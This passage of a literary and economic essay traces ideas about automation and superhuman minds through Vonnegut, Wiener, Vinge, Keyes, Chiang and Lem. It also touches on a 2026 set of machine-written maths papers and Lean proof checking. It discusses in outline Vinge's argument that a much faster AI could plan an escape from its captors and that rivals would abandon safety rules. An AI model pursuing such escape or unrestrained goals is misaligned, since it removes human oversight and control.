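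The leaders plan a revolution as moderate as their programme. On a map of Ilium they mark a dozen places to seize with as little damage as possible, and they plan for people to then replace the automatic controls, starting with the most important. But the crowds smash whatever they can reach. One man is proud of having blown up the sewage works. Another wants to wreck the bakery, and when Paul says they will need it, the man asks whether it is a machine. Most of the other cities fail to rise, and by the next morning Ilium is alone behind a police blockade. The leaders persuade themselves that the destruction was wise and that the town will show the world how to live with almost no machinery.

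Then they drive to the railway station and find a happy crowd around a broken vending machine. Bud Calhoun is repairing it, helped by the man who made the gasket. The machine dispenses Orange-O, a drink that hardly anyone in the country could stomach before the revolt. Now people queue for it and fetch wire for the repairers from the ruins of other machines. Once it works, Bud and his helper move on to the ticket machine. A boy nearby is searching the wreckage for a small motor so he can build a device that plays the drums.

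Paul concludes that people are already eager to rebuild the same nightmare, and he and the other leaders drive to the roadblock and surrender. He is a little hard on the people. The crowd at the station wanted something to do that required their skill, and never objected to vending machines as such. The wreckage gives them more of that work than the Corps ever did, but the work will run out. Once the ticket machine runs again, the station doesn't need a clerk, and after a few hundred such repairs the town won't need the repairers either. The boy doesn't want to put a drummer out of work, but his machine could do it, much as the player piano replaced the pianist. Bud's habit was never limited to engineers, so a revolution against engineers doesn't end it.

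### Wiener's warning and the economists' reply

Paul tells his secretary that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work, and he credits these ideas to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who expressed them in the 1940s. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he predicted that after the second revolution a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He thought the answer was a society that valued something other than buying and selling.

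*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949) reproduces Wiener's warning to the head of the car workers' union. He forecast factories without employees and a crisis within ten to twenty years. He suggested that the union could either start making such machines first and secure the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea. The first plan would have protected workers' incomes, but in *Player Piano* the people of Homestead already live partly on the proceeds of a tax on machines, and they are still miserable.

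Wiener liked science fiction and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Wiener, Norbert*, published two stories in April 1952. But he did not enjoy *Player Piano*. He complained that it used the names of living scientists, since one of the rebel leaders is a Professor von Neumann.

His forecast of mass unemployment did not come true. About 60 million Americans had jobs in 1952 and about 156 million in 2018. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give the standard explanation in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it. The product gets cheaper, so customers can spend more on other things, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. That alone may not make up for the loss. But new technology and spending also create tasks that did not exist before, and if people do them, demand for labour can recover.

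David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured the last effect in *New Frontiers* (2024). They compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles to identify the new titles in each decade. About 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in titles that did not exist in 1940. Even Homestead has one such worker, Alfy, who makes his living by betting saloon customers that he can name the tune a band is playing on a television with the sound off.

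The figure shows that a huge amount of new work appeared, but it does not show that the people who lost the old work got it. Until about 1980, most new job titles were in middle-paid factory and office work, which a displaced machinist might have hoped to get. Since then they have been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, badly paid services. Autor and his colleagues also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than before, while technologies that assist workers have not raised it any more than they used to.

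The reply also depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks, or at least cheaper. Through most of the twentieth century they were, because each machine did one thing. The first wind turbines created work for technicians because no existing machine could climb a tower and find a fault. If a general-purpose robot had been able to do that, it could have taken the job from the start, and the new task would have employed nobody. The 60 per cent figure covers decades when people had this advantage, so it can't show that they will keep it. *Accelerando* takes up the question of what would happen to wages if machines could do every task.

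Work that customers want a person to do might meet the condition however good the machines become. Paul and his friends once designed an automatic saloon, with conveyor belts to serve the drinks, purified air and scientifically comfortable seats. It drew enormous queues on its first day, but within a week five customers counted as a good day. Then someone opened a Victorian bar almost next door, with bad light and a probably dishonest bartender, and it was an immediate success because customers wanted a person behind the bar. But a single bartender and waitress can serve the whole room, and most of their customers have no work of their own.

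## Vernor Vinge's stories and the difficulty of describing greater minds

No machine in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* is more intelligent than Vonnegut himself. The computer EPICAC does an enormous number of calculations, but any reader can understand their purpose. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wanted to write about minds far better than a human one, but found that an author can't simply invent one.

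Writers can portray characters who are quicker or better informed than they are. Arthur Conan Doyle could spend a week on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes in a second, and he knew the culprit before Holmes did. But extra time and foreknowledge don't help writers describe thoughts they could not have had in a lifetime.

### A chimpanzee who knows too much

In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), Vinge recalls that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He assumed that scientists would try the link on chimpanzees first. His younger sister told him that the plot sounded dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!". John W. Campbell published it in 1966 in *Analog*, where he had also published *With Folded Hands* before the magazine took that name.

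The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret American base under Michigan. Scientists have linked his brain to a computer elsewhere in the tunnels to find out whether they could give people an encyclopaedic memory. A cable still connects that computer to the government's central archive. Norman would rather read science fiction than study history, so he copies the entire archive to get through his schoolwork. In it he learns that unauthorised use of top-secret material is punishable by death, so he wraps some novels, a typewriter and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts in a sheet and runs away.

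Vinge could write Norman because the chimpanzee has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and has gained mostly in memory. Norman can recall the manual for a light aircraft, but he still stalls the plane and crashes it into a swamp. He plainly out-thinks the humans only once, when he realises that the Soviet Union, which the Americans believe is almost finished, has a serious spy operation in the area. Vinge writes that many small details came together in Norman's mind and that he knew this "without any specific reason". The reader therefore never sees the one piece of reasoning that would have been beyond the generals.

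The base's commander, Pederson, wants to stop the project. His troops caught Norman partly by luck, and a human with the same equipment would be much harder to catch. If the scientists chose the wrong person, he says, the result could be "the death or domestication of the entire human race". Then an aide reports that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer, and that one of their leaders intends to use the finished system on himself. Pederson now has to let the American project continue. Vinge later argued in his 1993 essay, too, that people will build something they know to be dangerous if they think a rival is about to.

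Vinge never wrote the story he considered important, a sequel about the first enhanced human. When he tried something similar, Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise, and later added that they could also be senile. Campbell's ban was too sweeping, since Daniel Keyes had already told a story from inside an enhanced mind in 1959. But Vinge had extrapolated technology in the usual way and reached a point where he had nothing to write. He illustrates the difficulty by remarking that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but no dog ever could.

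### Marooned in Realtime: the people who missed it

Twenty years later, in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge made this gap the subject of a detective story. His characters can enclose things in a "bobble", a mirrored sphere inside which time stops. Someone who enters a bobble set for a century comes out a hundred years later, no older, and cannot go back. People use bobbles for protection, storage and long voyages, and criminals use them to get rid of inconvenient people. A thief sent the hero, a detective named Wil Brierson, into the far future this way.

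Sometime in the twenty-third century, everyone outside a bobble disappears. Travellers who emerge later find an empty Earth, with ruins that fit several explanations. Fifty million years later, Yelén and Marta Korolev are trying to gather the few hundred survivors in one place and time so that the human race can start again.

The survivors entered their bobbles at different dates, and each brought the technology of the day. The "low-techs", including Brierson, left first. The "high-techs" left in the last decades before the disappearance, and one of them can command more industrial and military power than a whole country had in the low-techs' time. Tunç Blumenthal, the last to leave, comes from only a few years after the other high-techs, but his world is already strange to them. Readers can see progress accelerating by comparing the characters, so Vinge doesn't have to lecture them about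 it. The gap in technology also affects politics, because rival groups of low-techs compete to govern the settlement but can govern only as far as the high-techs let them.

Brierson has to solve a murder by abandonment. During one of the group's jumps forward, someone tampers with the Korolevs' computers so that Marta stays outside the bobble. She survives alone for about forty years and leaves a diary. Only a high-tech could have done it, so Yelén can't trust her equals and hires Brierson. He is far behind the suspects in equipment, but they are still human, and he is good at recognizing ordinary motives and lies.

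The characters disagree about what happened to everyone else:

- Juan Chanson thinks that aliens exterminated humanity.
- Monica Raines, who prefers wildlife to people, thinks that humans destroyed themselves.
- Jason Mudge, a religious believer, thinks that it was the Second Coming.
- Blumenthal thinks that people had joined their minds so closely to computers and to each other that they turned into something else and left. To him, the survivors are like students who missed their graduation.

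The differences among the survivors support Blumenthal's view, because individual power was rising faster and faster when the record stops. But they support Raines's nearly as well, because if one household can outfight a nation, one household might also be able to kill everybody. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario" and a better explanation than the singularity for the absence of visible alien civilisations. According to SF Encyclopedia, the novel implies that humanity passed through a singularity. The story does suggest this, but nobody in it finds proof, and the one witness who came close left too early to know.

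### A Fire Upon the Deep: places where people still matter

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds do appear, and Vinge changes the laws of physics to stop them from running the whole plot. He divides the galaxy into zones, according to how much thinking is possible there:

- In the Unthinking Depths, around the galactic core, intelligence hardly works at all.
- In the Slow Zone, which contains Earth, human minds work normally, but nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes superhuman.
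- In the Beyond, ships can outrun light and automation gets better with distance from the core.
- In the Transcend, on the outside, live the Powers, minds that no human can understand.

If a ship carries a clever machine inwards through the zones, the machine becomes stupid. Vinge had already used this idea on a smaller scale in "Bookworm, Run!", where Norman starts to lose his intelligence about fifteen miles from his computer because the signals take too long. In reality the delay would be too short to matter, since light covers fifteen miles in about 80 millionths of a second, far less time than a nerve impulse lasts. The zones have no scientific basis either, but like the fifteen-mile limit, they let Vinge tie intelligence to a place.

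The plot begins when human researchers open an ancient archive in the Transcend and release a hostile Power, the Blight, which starts taking over civilisations in the Beyond. One family escapes with something that might stop the Blight and lands at the bottom of the Beyond, close to the Slow Zone. It can't operate at full strength there and has to send a fleet. Much of the galaxy's fate therefore depends for a while on two children, a librarian and some aliens with medieval technology.

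The aliens, called Tines, resemble dogs. A single Tine is little more than an animal, but a pack of about four to eight thinks together by sound and makes up one person. If a member dies and another takes its place, the person changes. Vinge believed that superhuman minds could merge, divide and copy parts of themselves, and the Tines let him explore something similar in characters no more intelligent than his readers.

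Trade also gives ordinary minds a role, as Damien Sullivan describes in one of the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Civilisations high in the Beyond make things that those lower down may understand but cannot produce, and exchange them for raw materials and art. Sullivan compares this with trade between rich and poor countries. He argues that the individuals in both are much alike, but the rich countries are better organised.

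All this depends on a law of nature that Vinge invented to keep people important, and nobody has reason to expect such protection on Earth. Even in the novel the protection is incomplete. A friendlier Power assembled one of the heroes, Pham Nuwen, from old remains and equipped him for its own purposes. He defeats the Blight by setting off a device that spreads the Slow Zone across much of the Beyond, ruining many civilisations. Greater minds supplied most of the plan that people carry out. In his 1998 replies, Vinge even mentions the zones as an example of how humans might mistake a superior intelligence for a force of nature.

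He also explains there that he assumed technical progress in the Slow Zone levels off after a few hundred years, and that people look back on the present as the "era of failed dreams". He used this setting for a prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), in which humans can have starships and a long history without producing a mind that Vinge can't describe.

### Other ways of keeping the greater mind offstage

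Other writers have used simpler methods. Some begin with animals. In James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), a cat and several rodents become more intelligent before the humans do. Some follow the people left behind, such as those in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* who are immune to the cells that transform everyone else. Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) opens long after an artificial intelligence has emerged and humanity has scattered through space. A story can also end before the event, as David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) does.

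These methods present evidence about the greater mind instead of the mind itself, and the kind of evidence varies. A story about an animal becoming more intelligent shows what that change might be like, but only up to readers' own level. People left behind can report what the new minds do but usually have to guess why. Characters in a story set much later know the consequences well but know the cause only from hearsay. A writer who ends the story early avoids mistakes about what comes next by making no claims about it.

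### The essay of 1993

Vinge set out the reasoning behind his fiction in a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay usually known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
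2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman mind.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. On that basis, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

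Vinge expected rapid change once machines surpassed human intelligence, because they could test solutions to problems much faster than humans can. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die. Humans can test many solutions in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans left other animals, and they would also work on building better machines. Good had said the same in 1965, but he hoped that the machine would be docile. Vinge thought that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

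The comparison is flawed because rabbits didn't design people, whereas a machine's designers have some say in its goals and might choose well. One of Vinge's two replies concerns keeping the machine locked up. He asks readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. While the captors spent an hour at lunch, the prisoner would have 114 years to plan an escape. Vinge calls this advantage in speed alone "weak superhumanity". In "strong superhumanity" the thinking is also better, and he points out that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. An author with plenty of time can imitate the weak kind, as Conan Doyle did, but Campbell's objection applies to the strong kind.

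Vinge's other reply is that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. Sledge's rules in *With Folded Hands* ruin everything because nobody can remove them, whereas Vinge feared that nobody would install effective rules at all. His argument assumes that safety always reduces performance, which is doubtful, since customers also pay for machines that follow instructions. The argument is stronger for an arms race, in which each side may accept a high risk of losing control because it thinks the alternative is defeat. Vinge considered competitive pressure in general so great that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

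### What becomes of people

Vinge expected humans to lose their economic role before the singularity, as a symptom of its approach. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a smaller and smaller elite. He wrote that "the predictions of true technological unemployment" would then finally come true. In 1998 he clarified that he meant persistent unemployment, not "job slots moving to new sectors". The economists' answer to Norbert Wiener assumes that such new sectors will appear and that machines will not take the new work too. Vinge gave a reason to expect that machines would take it. If each new machine can do more difficult work than the last, displaced workers must keep moving to harder work, and fewer of them can manage each step.

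Vinge thought humans might go extinct after the singularity, but that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. A superhuman mind might still need components of about human intelligence, even though humans themselves would no longer be useful. Some components might do nothing except process signals. Others might resemble people, but with a devotion to one task that would put a person in a mental hospital today.

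Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer than AI, since people would then take part in the change. The projects he suggested included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat a good program. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. Vinge also worried that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" and would bring instincts for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch need not have.

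Even Vinge's best case is unsettling. People would become their own successors and live as long as they liked, and those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly. But he thought a mind that never grew would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person who had wanted to live forever. According to *Vico's Singularity*, a blog post written shortly after Vinge's death in 2024, his essay gave rise to both sides of Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI, those who fear that uncontrolled machines will crush humanity and those who expect enhanced humans to spread through the cosmos.

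### The dates, seen from 2026

The range of dates Vinge gave for the singularity ends in about four years. Altman, Musk and Clark say that the singularity has begun, which would put it within that range, but their critics have the better case by Vinge's own test. He described minds that surpass human ones and a world that people can no longer follow, perhaps within a month or two of the first awakening. People still direct AI research and can read about each new system in the newspaper.

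He did better on the signs to look for. In 1998 he suggested that progress might stall because large software projects kept collapsing under their own complexity. He wrote that if engineers instead turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was likely, and within ten or fifteen years the best way to describe the most powerful systems might be in animal terms. In 2012, a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers now train the leading AI systems on examples instead of writing their rules by hand. The other sign, lasting mass unemployment, has not appeared.

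Vinge was less sure of the outcome than his date range suggests. When he ranked the possibilities for the mailing list in September 1998, he put a very sudden singularity, arising from large numbers of small connected computers, first and no singularity at all second. If no singularity has happened by the end of 2030, his estimate of how fast the technology would develop will have been wrong, but his argument about what a superhuman mind would do doesn't depend on the year.

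### How unpredictable is unpredictable?

The economist Robin Hanson thought that discussions of the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open email debate followed. Vinge was used to hearing that machines could never equal humans, but these critics mostly accepted that they could. They objected instead to his claim that nobody could know what would come afterwards.

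Hanson himself objected to Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish. A goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't think abstractly. Humans can, and they have language and several sciences of the mind, so someone could probably explain a greater mind to them slowly and in outline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if nothing about the singularity could be predicted, trying to bring about a good one would be pointless, because no one could tell which present actions would help. He also thought that superintelligent machines would probably have the values their creators gave them, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal.

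The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that a prediction only has to rate some futures as more likely than others, and the laws of physics already rule many out. The programmer Hal Finney challenged the comparison with insects. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, which is in effect a fairly good prediction of what some humans will do to it. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from people without understanding them.

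Finney's example is less comforting than it appears. Cockroaches can rely on people because human habits have changed little for thousands of years, and the species has had time to adapt through the deaths of many individuals. A mind that kept redesigning itself might not stay the same long enough for people to adapt to it. Bostrom's prediction also depends on the assumption that the creators succeed in passing on their values.

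Several critics also doubted the predicted speed of change. Hanson noted that engineers had used ever better computers for decades without designing chips at an accelerating rate, because the design problems had also become harder. He estimated that even if the total power of the world's computers came to determine economic growth, the economy might double about every two years. Growth roughly ten times as fast as today's would be extraordinary to live through, but people could still measure it and make plans.

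In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, whose view he had found increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an immense amount of unconscious processing beneath it. Such a being would seem like someone with astonishingly good hunches, which fairly describes Norman Simmons when he detects the spies. Vinge also agreed that people should speculate about such minds, and said that if the change came slowly, this speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

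Hanson complained on the mailing list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair. The strong version of Vinge's claim is probably false, and almost anyone who expects superhuman machines could accept the mild one.

However, the two men were partly asking for different things. Someone playing a modern chess program can be almost certain of losing and still have no idea what its tenth move will be. Hanson wanted forecasts of results, which are possible when people know what the greater mind is trying to achieve. A novelist also needs to know the individual actions that lead to the result. Campbell could therefore be right about fiction even if Vinge had exaggerated about the future. When Hanson later published an article on the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" in a comment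 that Hanson quoted on his blog. Vinge said that Hanson had avoided much of the distracting strangeness by keeping to economics, but that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part.

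## Flowers for Algernon, Understand and The Evolution of Human Science: enhanced minds and the people they leave behind

A writer who can't portray a mind greater than their own can still show a mind growing more intelligent. *Flowers for Algernon* (Keyes, 1959) does this by telling its whole story through the progress reports of Charlie Gordon, a 37-year-old factory janitor with an IQ of 68. Two doctors, Strauss and Nemur, expect to triple Charlie's intelligence with an operation already performed on a laboratory mouse called Algernon, which now beats Charlie at solving mazes. Charlie writes that Strauss told him to "rite down what I think".

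Charlie's early reports are full of mistakes. In April he discovers the comma and puts one after nearly every word. The next day he learns that there are other punctuation marks and uses them all at once. *Analysis of Daniel Keyes's Flowers for Algernon* (2021) notes that his grammar is correct a month after the operation. Spelling can't show any further progress after that, so Keyes changes what Charlie writes about. Charlie is shocked that the only ancient languages Nemur can read are Latin, Greek and Hebrew. Even when he tries to keep a conversation with his teacher, Miss Kinnian, simple, she has to ask what he meant about the mathematics of a concerto. Keyes never explains the mathematics, but readers who have watched Charlie learn to spell are willing to believe in it.

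At first, readers understand Charlie's life better than he does. He thinks the men at the factory are his friends because they laugh when he is around, but, as Studienet points out, they are laughing at him. He works this out in April, after they get him drunk and trip him at a party. Then he finds a better way to arrange the factory's machines, which will save the owner ten thousand dollars a year, partly in labour costs. He receives a 25-dollar bonus, but 840 people sign a petition demanding that he leave.

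Charlie's colleagues have some reason to worry about a man who saves labour, but they also miss having someone to look down on. By May, Miss Kinnian can't follow him, and he has quarrelled with the doctors. Keyes makes high intelligence look lonelier than it usually is, since many very intelligent people have friends. Charlie might have kept a few if the change had taken ten years instead of ten weeks.

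One evening a slow-witted boy drops a tray of dishes in a restaurant and the customers laugh at him. Charlie is probably the most intelligent person in the room, but he laughs too, until he remembers that people used to laugh at him in the same way. He then shouts at the customers to stop and decides to use his abilities to help people like the boy.

His research shows instead that the effects of the operation don't last. Artificially increased intelligence declines at a rate proportional to the size of the gain. Taken literally, a patient who gains twice as much as another also loses it twice as fast, so both would return to their starting points in the same amount of time. Algernon dies, and a dissection confirms the theory. In late June Charlie picks up a German article he had used, hoping it will help him understand his own work, and finds that he can no longer read German. His spelling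 mistakes return. He goes back to sweeping the factory, where the men who used to torment him now protect him. One night he goes to Miss Kinnian's class, forgetting that he is no longer in it, and she runs out crying.

### How Greco rebuilds his mind

Leon Greco, the narrator of Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), also becomes more intelligent through medical treatment, but he doesn't relapse. He is a designer in Boston who nearly drowned under ice. Doctors gave him a new drug, hormone K, which replaces damaged neurons. SuperSummary's *Stories of Your Life and Others*, a study guide to the collection that includes the story, and the informal *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* describe the stages that follow:

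1. The first treatment repairs the damage and improves on what was there before. Greco can repeat fourteen digits from memory, and he touches up a hologram for a client while chatting with a friend.
2. The doctors give him more of the hormone for a study. He begins to see patterns in whole subjects and to weigh up a situation in seconds. He also breaks into a government database, where he learns that patients with the worst brain damage gain the most. When the CIA takes an interest in him, he robs a courier van of another dose and runs.
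3. In New York he learns physical skills in two or three attempts and controls his own heart rate. He starts a poem in ten languages, then finds existing languages too limited and designs one in which every equation can also be a sentence.
4. He reaches a plateau and injects the stolen dose, his fourth, knowing that it may damage his brain. After violent convulsions he finds that "I can see my own mind operating."

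The fourth stage differs in kind from the others. In a note on the story, quoted by SuperSummary, Chiang says he had wondered when better memory and faster pattern recognition would add up to a fundamentally different way of thinking. His answer is self-knowledge. Greco's new language can describe his thinking, including the act of describing it, and statements in the language can edit themselves. He can identify the process that makes him nervous and rewrite it, while most people can do little about their nervousness beyond noticing it.

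This is recursive self-improvement, because he uses each improvement to his mind to make further ones. He soon reaches another limit, since he can redesign his thoughts but not his brain. He decides that no brain could sustain the mind he wants and plans to link his own to computers. Nobody has invented the machines this requires, so he intends to release a series of scientific breakthroughs and let the rest of the world build the machines for him.

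The *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* point out that Greco can't say anything Chiang couldn't have thought of, so Greco doesn't recite his poem or prove any of his theorems. The reader has to take most of Greco's genius on trust.

### Two minds that understand each other perfectly

Five of Greco's stocks fall at once, and the companies' initials are an anagram of his name. The message is from Reynolds, another patient, who began treatment about two weeks before him. They meet in Philadelphia and exchange discoveries. Reynolds sums up a new theory of society in five words, and Greco replies with seven that correct it and draw a further conclusion.

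Greco wants to understand everything, and thinks understanding is beautiful enough to need no further purpose. Reynolds wants to save the world, and sees intelligence as the means to do it. He plans to enhance a few assistants and to deal with any who become a threat. He is dedicated to humanity but, as SuperSummary notes, no longer cares much about individuals. Greco's plans would disrupt Reynolds's, and the two men agree that further discussion is pointless, so they fight.

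Greco tries to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain by driving up his blood pressure. Reynolds has never studied this method, but he works out a defence within a second. Greco then builds a simulation of his own mind to receive anything Reynolds says and examine it slowly before it reaches his real mind. This protects him only from new messages, and Reynolds has already arranged for him to see and hear a series of harmless things. When Reynolds says the word "Understand", Greco's mind assembles them into a pattern that destroys it. Greco believed he could see all of his own thinking, but he had not noticed these memories.

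The two may not be equally intelligent, since Reynolds wins and SuperSummary calls his intelligence "equal or greater". But they are close enough for each to follow everything the other says, and this understanding doesn't bring their goals any closer. If their dispute were over facts, sharing their discoveries should have settled or at least narrowed it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

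Philosophers who think reason can discover moral truths might reply that either Greco or Reynolds is making a mistake. A story in which neither notices a mistake can't refute this, but Chiang describes their disagreement in enough detail for readers to look for a contradiction, and there doesn't seem to be one. The hormone also made Greco better at getting what he already wanted. He was arrogant and solitary long before he drowned, and he tells one of his doctors that his ideas about education didn't fit with his professors'.

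This supports a fairly weak claim, that a brilliant mind with unusual aims is possible. A stronger claim is that such a mind need not be more complicated or less efficient than one with aims people would approve of. The aims of the minds people actually build will depend on how people build them, so neither claim is enough to predict those aims.

Chiang also doesn't explain why such intelligent men can't reach an agreement. Greco could have offered to move somewhere remote and publish nothing, and might have preferred that to a fight he could lose. The most likely reason is that neither could trust the other to keep his word. Greco can rewrite his own motives, so even a sincere promise from him would be unreliable a week later.

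As he dies, Greco says that ordinary people might mistake Reynolds for a tyrant, but that Reynolds's judgment is sound and that greed and ambition don't apply to an enhanced mind. Greco's own conduct is evidence against this, since he is enhanced too and was ready to use the whole world's industry to satisfy his curiosity. Reynolds may judge perfectly how to reach his goals, but the people he means to save have an interest in which goals he picks, and he doesn't ask them.

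Chiang took a different view in his essays. In 2017 he discussed a hypothetical machine that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to pick more. He thought it resembled a technology start-up, which also pursues growth without considering the consequences, and that the people who feared it were imagining capitalism. He has kept to this view. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it.

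Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts the comparison but objects to the conclusion. Facebook's employees know that users enjoy seeing their friends in person, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. If a company can know what people value and still not care, a machine might do the same. The objection is hard to answer, and Greco illustrates it well, since he understands ordinary people well enough to control their hormones but finds them boring.

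### Golem XIV stops talking

In *Golem XIV* (1981), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a machine that cares about neither saving people nor using them. The American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan its wars, but the fourteenth announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines or America's position in the world. The generals give it up, and it goes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists.

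Golem has no personality of its own, and puts one on when it talks to people. In its first lecture it tells them that organisms are only a way for the genetic code to copy itself, and that human intelligence was a by-product of evolution. It says that people who want to become much more intelligent will have to give up being human. In a later lecture it talks about itself and the levels of intelligence above its own, and says that communication breaks down between levels. Then it falls silent. The scientists don't know whether it has moved to a higher level, failed in the attempt or lost interest.

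Lem's Golem complicates the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. Its makers gave it a goal, and it outgrew that goal by thinking. Another computer in the series, Honest Annie, is even less willing to talk. Lem therefore suggests that minds might become more alike as they grow more intelligent, sharing an indifference to human affairs rather than kindness. But he barely explains why the generals failed, and an engineer might say that they never properly gave Golem the goal.

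Reynolds kills his rival and intends to manage everyone else, whereas Golem harms nobody. Its human colleagues publish the transcripts it leaves behind, with forewords and an afterword, and continue to argue about them.

### Science that people can only interpret

Whole professions do this work in a one-page story by Chiang (2000), which *Nature* published on 1 June 2000 as "Catching crumbs from the table". Chiang retitled it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. He wrote it as an editorial in a future scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier.

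A gene therapy, given to an embryo before its brain starts to develop, produces "metahumans". They exchange findings directly between brains by "digital neural transfer", and what appears in print is a translation that puzzles even the cleverest ordinary scientists. Some of these scientists have left the field. The others practise what Chiang calls hermeneutics, the interpretation of work that metahumans have done:

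- Some try to decipher the translated papers. Experiments have recently confirmed one reading of a set of papers on genetics that were ten years old.
- Some take metahuman devices apart to find out what physical principles they use. They don't expect to make competing products.
- Some observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. They have detected strange neutrinos coming from a particle collider under the Gobi Desert, using a portable detector that metahumans also invented and that nobody else understands.

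Critics in the story compare this work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could buy steel tools from Europeans. The editorial replies that Native Americans needed their own tools because they were competing with the Europeans, whereas metahumans compete with nobody and the economy provides plenty for all. Ordinary people can't become metahumans either, because the therapy doesn't work after birth. Parents who choose it for a child must either let the child grow incomprehensible to them or withhold the neural link, which would severely deprive the child. Almost no one chooses the therapy any more, so ordinary humanity will survive, and the editorial argues that humans should keep their own science.

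These people's obsolescence is almost purely intellectual. They have enough to live on and nobody threatens them, but no one needs their thinking. The editorial offers the consolation that ordinary humans, "no smarter than we", invented the technology that created metahumans. This is true but not very helpful, since a parent who taught a grandmaster to play chess can take some credit for his career and still be unable to beat him.

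The editorial's better argument is that metahumans may overlook uses for their discoveries because they don't share ordinary people's concerns. For example, a metahuman might not think to look for a treatment that gradually raised adults to the metahuman level, though it would matter enormously to ordinary people. If intelligence doesn't determine what someone cares about, the most intelligent scientists will leave some questions unasked, and other people will have to ask them. Someone would still have to find the treatment, though, and ordinary scientists might do better to persuade a metahuman to try than to look for it themselves.

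### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In September the company had credited the same model with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, in The Next Web, says the collection includes a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie, and a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

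A Lean proof starts from definitions and axioms and spells out even the steps a human author might call obvious. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic, regardless of whether a professor or a machine wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it convincing. If the kernel accepts a complete proof and nobody has added an extra axiom, the formal statement is almost certainly true.

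Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives zero by default, so 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero also gives zero. These conventions are convenient, but a careless author could use them to "prove" something that means much less than it appears to. An author might also include two contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. The kernel can't detect either mistake, because the logic is sound. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, but people won't know what they have proved unless a person who knows the subject does it.

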